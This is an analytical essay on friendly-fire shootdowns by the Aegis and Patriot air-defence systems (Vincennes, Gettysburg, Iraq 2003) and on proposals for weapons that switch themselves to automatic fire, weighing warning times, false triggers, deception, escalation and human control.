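The Vincennes's radar showed the airliner climbing. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the confusion came largely from the airliner's track number. The Vincennes had been tracking it as 4474, while the frigate USS Sides tracked it as 4131. The Aegis computer matched the two ships' tracks, kept 4131 for the airliner, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman toward its carrier. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American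 jet. The airliner was closing at 360 knots. Another passage from the history, reprinted in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, adds that the airliner was sending only the correct civilian identification code.

The captain of Sides saw that the aircraft was climbing and emitting none of an F-14's radar signals, and he judged it to be an airliner. But he assumed that Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture than he did, so he kept his judgment to himself.

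Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), contradicted what the Pentagon had first told the public. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside the normal air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour, inside the corridor.

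The computer seems to have contributed to the error, although Time reported that the leaked findings attributed it to the men rather than the machines. The computer held the right height and speed, but during the battle it had reused a number that the captain, Rogers, still had in mind. His standard of proof made this worse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe later explained that Rogers never got the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. The airliner was unlikely to provide that evidence because its pilots did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

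Unlike Stark's watch, this crew was overloaded, so a workload trigger could well have switched the ship to automatic. If the active rule had been like the invented Aegis rule for low, fast cruise missiles, the computer would have held fire, because it reads height directly from the track without having to look it up by track number. But the crew could still have fired by hand and, given what it believed, presumably would have.

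A rule covering hostile aircraft would have been more dangerous, because an automatic mode would have relied on the crew's mistaken identification of the airliner as an F-14. A system-invoked shift would therefore have made no difference under the narrow rule, and under the broad one the ship would probably have shot down the airliner slightly sooner.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg directed air defence for the group of ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December 2024, it shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets and narrowly missed a second. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) attributes the misidentification to poor joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on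 the cruiser, meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake.

Air Force Times gives the fullest account of the night. It uses Greenwich time, which puts the shots on the evening of the 21st. The carrier group launched strikes on Yemen at around 5 p.m. From about 6 until just after 9, the group lost Link 16, the data network its ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors about it. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, an American official said the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. The crew therefore had good reason to expect more.

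As the jets were returning, the watch in Gettysburg's combat information centre was changing over, and the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage to let a helicopter land on the cruiser. The ship's friend-or-foe system and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead were both malfunctioning. Observers on Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Two Super Hornets appeared on the displays as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

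Between 11:25 and 11:26, Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two Super Hornets. The first jet's crew watched the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. The second crew lit their afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Gettysburg was tracking a third jet but did not fire at it.

A military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed at 11:25 that one of the supposed missiles now had blue tracks, which mark friendly aircraft. Then someone on the radio told them to stop shooting. The officer running the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators thought the admiral in charge should have prevented the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

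Gettysburg's equipment had been failing for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes findings that the friend-or-foe display showed out-of-date returns and sometimes did not match replies with data from another network. The people on watch did not know the system was down. Navy officials said part of the fault lay in software used across the fleet, and that they had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the malfunctions it lists unless "mechanical" excludes software and electronics.

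The crew also had little practice with the carrier. Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strikes, and members of its watch did not understand when the aircraft were due to leave or return.

The inquiry, as quoted by Task & Purpose, judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also found that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited what he could do, and that people across the group had the information and time to prevent the shot. The Navy replaced Hodges in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the group.

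On both Vincennes and Gettysburg, the crew believed something their display did not show. Vincennes's crew believed an aircraft was diving when the ship's radar showed it climbing, and Gettysburg's crew concluded that two objects displayed as unknown were missiles. An analyst who spoke to the American Homefront Project (2025) also compared the two incidents, but warned instead that what people see on a screen can be deceptive.

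An automatic mode would have started from the same unknown tracks. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explained how this could have happened in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy published its findings. He wrote that Aegis electronically challenges a target before every missile launch and will not fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. He said those replies were getting stuck in the ship's command computer, along with the jets' reports of their own position and identifications made from an aircraft's radar signals. If he is right, the ship's automatic safeguard failed because the reply never reached it, and a weapon that had switched itself to automatic would have relied on the same safeguard.

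Eyer thought these faults made the shot inevitable. The official finding that people had enough information to prevent it is more persuasive, and some of his own details support it. One operator on Gettysburg had received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar picture, and someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly. A person could have acted on either piece of information, but a doctrine statement cannot take account of what an operator remembers or hears over the radio.

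The workload trigger that Rouse's argument supports would quite likely have gone off on Gettysburg that night, with an attack under way and the watch changing. It would likely have gone off on Vincennes too, but not on Stark or Hanit, whose crews had little to do. It would therefore have switched the weapons to automatic on the two ships that were about to shoot at the wrong aircraft, but not on the two that needed defending.

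What Gettysburg would then have done depends on its active rules, which are not public. A jet slowing down to land might have been too slow for a strict rule about cruise missiles, and in that case the crew could still have fired on it by mistake. Under a looser rule that covered any unidentified track approaching the ships, the computer could have fired on each jet, including the third Super Hornet, within seconds of it coming into range.

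## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In spring 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in less than two weeks, killing three airmen. The software had twice reported an enemy missile where there was none, and the crews believed their displays. On Vincennes and Gettysburg, by contrast, people had drawn wrong conclusions from what their displays showed.

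### What a Patriot crew does in each mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, from which two people ran engagements in 2003. It answers to a battalion headquarters that coordinates several batteries. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the computer detects and classifies an object, but the system does not fire until the crew authorises the shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

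Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard was designed for the opening salvo of a nuclear war, when almost any mistake seemed preferable to letting a warhead through. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. An Aegis captain can set different rules for different threats, but Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement once it has started.

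When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to take part in each step. Critics still dispute how many Scuds Patriot hit, but the Army left the war confident in automatic mode and kept using it.

Launchers also have a readiness status, which the crew sets separately from the mode. A launcher in standby cannot fire, whatever the mode.

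| Engagement mode | Launchers in standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No shot | Fires if the crew approves |
| Automatic | No shot | Fires unless the crew stops it |

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at almost 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic friend-or-foe query, got no reply and launched. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

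The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile. Its criteria covered the many types available worldwide instead of the few that Iraq might have had, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query, though a transponder without power might not have answered that either.

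The crew also had little means of checking the symbol. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could contact battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry describes this operation as "autonomous", meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that its weapon fired by itself.

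Accounts differ on which mode the battery was in when it shot down the Tornado. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) describes it as being in a semi-autonomous mode in which a person approved the shot, which fits the British finding that the crew launched the missile. Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's decision to rely on automatic mode, and writes that batteries could "remain" in it after the Tornado was lost. Both accounts may be right, because Hawley also mentions a "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that a battery could engage ballistic missiles automatically while still requiring approval for other targets. The British account is the best evidence for this shot, and it indicates that a person decided to fire.

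The accounts also differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. The British figure seems more reliable, because Hawley gives his as an example of how little time ballistic missiles allow, but the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

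The difference matters because the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since the aircraft's path was changing. A crew with a minute to decide might have spent part of it waiting. But this crew believed a missile was heading for its own radar, and the Army had trained it to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

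If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, management by consent worked as designed but did not protect the Tornado, because the people giving consent had little information beyond the computer's label and a friend-or-foe check that had also failed.

### The F/A-18 and the order to make launchers ready, 2 April

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers in standby and leave the engagement mode on automatic, rather than switch to semi-automatic. Breaking Defense reports that they did this so the batteries would keep tracking possible threats and be ready to fire at a moment's notice.

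On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and battalion headquarters accepted the report. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. One of the F/A-18 pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

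There was no ballistic missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software procurement contributes to military accidents, Patriot radars placed close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles that did not exist. The physicist Theodore Postol had suggested something similar to MIT Technology Review in 2005. Hawley thinks the interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile on arrival and found White's aircraft instead.

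Central Command said more simply in its summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), that the crews mistook the aircraft for a missile and that the matching reports made everyone increasingly confident. If the radars were interfering with each other, that confidence was misplaced, because both reports came from the same error.

The summary also poses a problem for Hawley's account. According to the Washington Post, it says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, another news story about the same summary, reports that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", which is much closer to Hawley's version. The story also reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but doesn't explain how. A short public summary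 could easily have described an order to get ready as an order to launch, particularly since the order did lead to a launch.

Scharre tells the same story but cites correspondence with Hawley, so his version is not independent support. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement after the launch. This is a better clue, because it would be an odd charge against someone who had meant to fire. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted, and Hawley thought the recommendation unfair. Hawley had also read the boards' classified reports and interviewed people who knew the system. His account is probably right, though it rests heavily on one well-placed person.

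If so, the tactical director gave the machine engagement authority without knowing it. The system had been in automatic mode all along, and only the launchers' standby status had kept the decision with people. A routine step in preparing to fire ended that status. The firing key on an Aegis ship blocks launches in a similar way, but the captain in Scharre's simulator demonstration ordered it turned knowing that the computer would then fire. The director in Iraq either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Researchers have studied similar failures of mode awareness at length in airline cockpits.

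A rule that only a person may give a weapon more authority would not have prevented this, because a person made the change, but requiring that person to confirm its consequence might have. Semi-automatic mode would have given the director the intended second look for as long as a supposed ballistic missile allowed, though none of these accounts gives that time in seconds. Even so, the director might well have approved the shot, since two batteries agreed and confidence was rising.

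### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth. The board also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, without hurting anyone.

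The board identified three shortfalls. First, the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot's way of operating did not suit the war. Its protocol was "largely automatic" and its operators had learned to trust the software, which would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights.

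That ratio makes even a rare error dangerous. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones, and a crew that trusted every report would have been wrong about half the time. Patriots actually shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. For someone deciding whether to approve a shot, the relevant figure is the share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft, which for American Patriots was two of eleven, or 18 per cent.

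The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. This would shift authority back toward operators, but it would have done little to protect the Tornado unless they also had better information.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The general was worried that crews did not seem to take in what their displays showed. Hawley's team concluded that the problem began long before crews sat down at their consoles.

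The designers had automated whatever they could and left the operators to monitor the system and override it when it was wrong. Hawley found that nobody had properly established what this remaining job involved or whether people could do it. Tests going back to the 1980s had shown that the software misclassified tracks. Patriot's developers assumed that crews would catch these errors but never checked that they could. *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, 2014) reports that the Army either did not tell crews about the problem or gave them little idea what to do about it.

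Training made matters worse because it consisted largely of drills, which rewarded crews for carrying out a sequence quickly. After the 1991 war, the Army had cut both training and the experience level of crews, on the theory that automation needed less skill. It often put its newest people at the consoles and soon moved them to other jobs. The crews of 2003 did what the Army had taught them, so Hawley and his colleagues did not blame them.

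Hawley's sharpest conclusion is that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever its formal mode. If he is right, engagement authority can drift to a machine over years without anyone changing a setting, because crews come to accept whatever it recommends. (Experiments comparing approval with veto test how far the choice between them affects this.)

*Machine Failing* doubts that more expert crews would have reduced the risk much, because the friend-or-foe failures left crews too little time and information to overrule the computer. It puts more weight on a procurement process, also criticised by Hawley, that consulted operators only when the design was nearly finished. But the British inquiry suggests that expertise could have mattered in the Tornado shootdown, since a Patriot crew that knew how the software confused aircraft with missiles would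 have had a reason to wait. In the F/A-18 shootdown, knowing which mode the batteries were in would have mattered more than skill at reading tracks.

### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific authorisation for each engagement. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriots needed to stop, so the effect of the restriction was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

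The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Like standby, it prevents automatic engagements, but it requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. While Weapon Safe is on, making a launcher ready no longer amounts to permission to fire. This addresses the F/A-18 problem, but someone still has to know whether the control is on.

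The Army also tried out a battalion-level fire coordination centre, because it believed two people in a van could no longer handle engagements alone, and added more oversight of decisions to fire. It began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong.

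He was much less satisfied with the rest. In an operational test of software meant to fix the problems of 2003, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had since corrected the problems in both the system and the training. A year later, Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Training was not much longer, and operators still left their posts before they became proficient. Hawley had worked on those tests, so his account deserves more weight, at least for the period up to 2017.

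### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026

The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026. Early accounts blamed ground-based air defences, which would invite comparison with 2003, but later press reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. If the later reports are right, no ground battery's mode affected the outcome. Even if a battery did fire, that alone would not show whether a person had approved the shot, so the losses are not yet evidence for or against automatic modes.

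## The proposal that a weapon should switch itself to automatic under attack

The Patriot crews of 2003 had a highly automatic weapon in a war with very few enemy missiles. The case for a weapon that switches itself to automatic starts from the opposite situation, in which many missiles arrive together and the crew cannot assess them all in time. The argument draws on several writers, and its steps are roughly these:

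1. Some attacks leave less time than a person needs to approve each shot.
2. Crews are busiest in the attacks where defence matters most, and a busy crew may not notice that it needs automatic mode or get round to turning it on.
3. A machine can detect a fast attack or an overloaded crew soon enough to do something about it.
4. Letting a missile through is usually worse than accepting some extra risk of a wrong shot.
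5. Therefore the weapon should switch itself to automatic when it detects either a fast attack or an overloaded crew.

Scharre and Horowitz (2015) address the shortage of time in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire under human supervision without approval for each shot, and they explain that in some attacks a crew could not defend itself effectively if it stopped to approve every engagement. Rouse made the point about overload. De Greef and Arciszewski came closest to concluding that a weapon should switch itself to automatic, with their separate mechanism for a hostile missile that a warship's crew has not engaged by the time it reaches a set distance. Scharre and Horowitz do not draw that conclusion. The weapons they describe follow rules that people set, and a person can halt them.

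CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) extends the reasoning from single weapons to the software that coordinates many of them. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people cannot keep up with the data and tempo of future drone warfare. They expect software eventually to make decisions from detection through to the choice of weapon, in defence as well as attack. If such software switched an air-defence battery to automatic, the shift would be system-invoked, even though the command came from outside the battery.

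American officials have also begun to treat administrative delay as a risk. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told approval authorities to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo that directs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Both memos mainly concern buying and fielding equipment, not permission to fire. Applied to decisions to fire, the same practice would be one-sided, because it would record only the risks of holding fire.

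### How long a warship has

A missile flying just above the sea stays below the radar's horizon until it is quite close. The distance at which a radar can first detect it is approximately

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The constant allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly around the curve of the earth. For a radar 25 metres above the water and a missile at 4 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (5 + 2), or about 29 kilometres.

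The warning time then depends on the missile's speed. The last column below is based on Prengaman and colleagues' estimate that a person typically needs 15 seconds to make one decision.

| Attacker | Speed | Time from horizon to ship | Decisions that fit, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower anti-ship missile | 290 m/s | 99 seconds | 6 |
| Faster anti-ship missile | 900 m/s | 32 seconds | 2 |
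| Propeller-driven drone | 50 m/s | nearly 10 minutes | 38 |

Deciding whether to fire at eight missiles takes 120 seconds, which is more than the crew has at either missile speed. The time left for decisions is even shorter because the ship must also confirm the track and its interceptor needs time to reach the missile. If those steps take a total of 20 seconds, one person can approve five shots against the slower missiles and none against the faster ones.

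Automatic systems are much quicker than human operators. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems that at least 60 countries have operated. Several of the short-range ones, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. Adding a 15-second human decision would more than triple that time.

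The table also shows that drones and missiles cause different problems. A drone flying at 50 metres a second gives the crew plenty of time, and is dangerous mainly because so many can arrive at once. CSIS reports that Russia attacked Ukrainian cities with about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in October 2025. A large wave could easily require more than the 38 decisions in the table, but ten minutes is more than enough for somebody to turn on an automatic mode.

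A faster response also would not save every overwhelmed defence. According to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles overwhelmed Saudi Arabia's air defences in September 2019 and halved the country's crude oil output. A defence can be overwhelmed because it detects the attack too late or has too few interceptors in the right place, and switching to automatic would fix neither problem.

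Better sensors can provide far more time than a faster decision can. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft at 8,000 metres could detect the missile about 377 kilometres away, giving more than 20 minutes' warning at 290 metres a second. But ships cannot count on having such an aircraft, and the radar on the one above Gettysburg was malfunctioning.

### One decision for a whole raid

The arithmetic is a strong argument against approving every shot, but it doesn't show that the weapon has to change its own mode, because a person can open automatic mode for the whole raid with one decision. That decision takes 15 seconds instead of 120, and the captain can make it an hour before the attack. Galluch, the Aegis captain, had arranged for a single button to activate his saturation rules. Even if nobody expected the attack, a person who took 15 seconds to recognise it and press the button would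 leave the weapon 84 seconds to engage the slower missiles and 17 to engage the faster ones.

So the argument for self-switching applies only when nobody presses the button in time. Surprise can cause this, as it did in different ways on Stark and Hanit, where the crews did not believe a missile was coming. A crew may also be so busy with the first few tracks that nobody thinks of the button, or the first missile may have killed or injured the people who could press it.

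The closest published plans for a missing crew concern uncrewed vehicles that lose contact with their controllers. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* describes three rules such a vehicle might follow. Under a "fail-safe" rule, it attacks only targets that people have already approved, and defends itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. A "fail-dangerous" rule also allows limited lethal force in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" rule allows attacks on new targets as well. The last two are system-invoked shifts triggered by the loss of contact. Scharre thinks limited self-defence might be warranted, but doubts the need for anything broader. The rule for Israel's Trophy is even more cautious, since the system reportedly shuts down when an uncrewed vehicle loses its link.

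On a crewed ship, the trigger would need to be a sign that the crew is disabled, not just quiet. A console could display a message during an attack and switch the weapon to automatic only if nobody acknowledged it. A crew that doesn't acknowledge the message while missiles are approaching is probably unable to respond, but one that is slow to engage a track may still be thinking. This seems the most defensible form of self-switching because it takes authority from the crew only when they may be unable to use it.

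Another good argument from proponents is that the weapon would spend less time in automatic. If only people can switch it to automatic, a careful captain may do so early and leave it there. If it stays in automatic for six hours and the raid lasts 100 seconds, friendly aircraft are exposed to an automatic weapon for 216 times as long as necessary. A reliable trigger would remove nearly all of that exposure.

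However, the captain could get much the same benefit by adding the trigger to a doctrine statement. The rule might allow automatic fire only when at least four fast, low tracks approach together. A single friendly fighter returning low and fast would then not be fired on automatically, as it could be under the same rule without the trigger. Here the trigger narrows what the captain has authorised, but it would widen the machine's authority if it could turn on automatic mode when the captain had authorised nothing.

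### False triggers

Real saturation raids are rare, so infrequent errors would matter as much for a trigger as they did for Patriot's software in Iraq. Suppose a ship spends 200 days at sea and meets one such raid, and its trigger goes off by mistake once every 1,200 hours, or four times in the 4,800 hours at sea. Four of the ship's five shifts to automatic would be wrong, even though the trigger was right in more than 99.9 per cent of hours.

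After a false shift, the weapon fires only if something near the ship meets the conditions for firing. Whether the trigger is worth having depends on what happens after each kind of shift. Suppose it saves the ship in one real raid out of ten, because in the other nine the crew would have turned on automatic mode anyway or the defence would have failed. Suppose also that one false shift in 40 ends with the weapon shooting down a friendly aircraft. For each real raid, the trigger then saves an average of 0.1 ships and causes the loss of 0.1 friendly aircraft.

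A navy might accept that if the aircraft is a fighter with two people in it and the ship has a crew of 200, but it would be a terrible decision if the aircraft is an airliner with 290 people aboard. These figures are invented, and the real ones would depend mainly on how much friendly and civilian traffic is nearby, which a trigger based only on the crew's workload does not measure. Designers already require some automatic ship defences to go many years between false engagements, and a self-switching weapon would need a comparable limit on false shifts to automatic.

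Scharre points out that people tend to make different mistakes, while copies of the same software can all make the same one. Self-switching increases this risk for ships that share their tracks over a data network, because one false raid in the shared tracks could switch the whole group to automatic at once.

### Poor identification and deliberate deception

If a heavy attack switches the weapon to automatic, the computer does more of the identification just when the evidence is likely to be poor. Friendly fighters may be chasing drones back toward the ships, and jamming or damage may have cut the data links.

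People also identify aircraft badly in those conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, cites research showing that people rely more on automated recommendations as time runs short, so removing the person may change little. Scharre similarly compares defence against a saturation attack to fast chess. A person working with a computer used to play better than the computer alone, but in games with 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person adds nothing and may introduce mistakes. The comparison has a serious weakness, because there is never any doubt about which side a chess piece belongs to, whereas an aircraft can be misidentified.

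Designers can build some protection for friendly aircraft into the machine. C-RAM, the land version of Phalanx, automatically marks a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft it tracks. According to Scharre, a person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. If a weapon like this switched itself to automatic, it would lose the human check but could keep the sectors. However, the sectors would protect only aircraft that the system had recognised as friendly, and Gettysburg's displays showed jets from its own carrier as unknown.

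Sensors that capture an image of the target could help more. Bode and Watts quote the maker of Crotale, a French short-range system, as saying that, unlike radar, the infrared camera in a recent upgrade can show whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. But someone has to look at the picture, and in automatic mode they may have six seconds to do it.

An enemy could also deliberately set off the trigger. Scharre uses the term "behavioral hacking" for exploiting the predictable responses of an automatic system. If a ship switches to automatic when it detects eight incoming tracks, the enemy can send eight cheap drones when an airliner is due overhead, or send them just to make the ship waste its interceptors. It can also send seven missiles and stay below the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret would help for a while, but an enemy willing to lose a few drones could find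 it by experiment.

A captain could fall for the same trick and press the button. But people can sometimes tell that a reported attack makes no sense, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983. A new warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds, and the false report would have set off any trigger designed to respond automatically to the system's launch warnings.

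Petrov's case applies only partly to ships, because he was deciding what to report and Soviet leaders would have had some minutes to respond, whereas a ship's crew may have half a minute before a missile hits. It still suggests that a person should decide whether to enter automatic mode when there are minutes to do so. For most raids, the crew can make that decision well before the first missile crosses the horizon.

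### Escalation between automatic systems

If both sides have self-switching weapons, one side's switch to automatic could also trigger the other's. Suppose one navy's drone strays close to another navy's ship during a crisis. The ship switches itself to automatic and shoots down the drone. The first navy's sensors detect the missile launch, and its ships switch to automatic too. Each step was defensive, but aircraft from both sides are now flying near weapons that nobody decided to switch to automatic.

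Scharre's model for this is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. According to the first official report, an automated program completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it and to one another. Later investigators disputed this account, and American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre thinks the trading programs at least made the fall worse. He warns that automatic weapons could cause a "flash war" in the same way, in which fighting spreads before anyone can stop it.

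The analogy fits some weapons better than others. A trading program can respond to any price, but a gun that fires only at missiles within a mile or so of its own ship gives the other side little to react to, so a chain of reactions among such guns would probably die out. Scharre himself thinks today's supervised defences are clearly valuable. They protect occupied ships, bases and vehicles, fire at objects rather than people, and have operators nearby who can physically disable them. The danger is greater if self-switching spreads to long-range missiles or to the software CSIS expects, which would choose weapons for attack as well as defence.

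Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. Foreign Policy (2018) observed that battlefields have nothing similar. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has since proposed an equivalent for military AI that would automatically narrow a system's scope once a conflict's intensity passed a set threshold. This would be a system-invoked change toward less automatic operation.

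The circuit-breaker proposal conflicts directly with the argument from speed, because the same sudden increase in incoming fire could trigger both the switch to automatic, which gives the weapon more authority, and the circuit breaker, which takes authority away. Designers could perhaps reconcile them by letting a weapon switch itself to automatic only against missiles about to hit, while the circuit breaker restricted all longer-range fire. Even then, a country that installed the circuit breaker unilaterally would restrain only its own forces, because no authority could impose it on both sides in a war the way regulators impose a trading halt on everyone at an exchange.

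### Whether someone must be in control when the weapon fires

Bode and Watts dispute the premise of the argument from speed. They argue that air defences have already made human control "meaningless" in some situations, partly because nobody can weigh a decision in a few seconds and partly because designers have steadily given operators less to do. They call the need for speed something of a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the demand for faster reactions leads to more automation. In their view, operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation, and can question the system's recommendations.

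They are right about the six seconds, but their argument about faster missiles is less convincing. Attackers may build faster missiles partly to beat faster defences, but a ship that slows its own defence today will still face missiles travelling at 900 metres a second.

I think Bode and Watts's account counts against letting a weapon switch itself to automatic. They note that air defences must be actively switched to automatic, and that choice can come before the attack, when there is still time to consider what is flying nearby. If people can no longer judge individual shots, the choice of mode may be the last real decision they have. The account could also seem to support self-switching, because little is lost by removing an approval that is already meaningless, but I think that argument applies only to the approval of individual shots.

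Others doubt that anyone must be in control when the weapon fires. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can responsibly use weapons they cannot supervise or stop, provided they set suitable limits beforehand. He compares such a weapon to a smart office thermostat that its owner can adjust only early in the morning. The thermostat responds to the owner's clothing and the sunlight in ways the owner cannot follow, and it may make the office too cold for a visitor with a medical condition. Wood holds that the owner would still be in control of the thermostat, and that the owner's mistake would be forgetting about the visitor.

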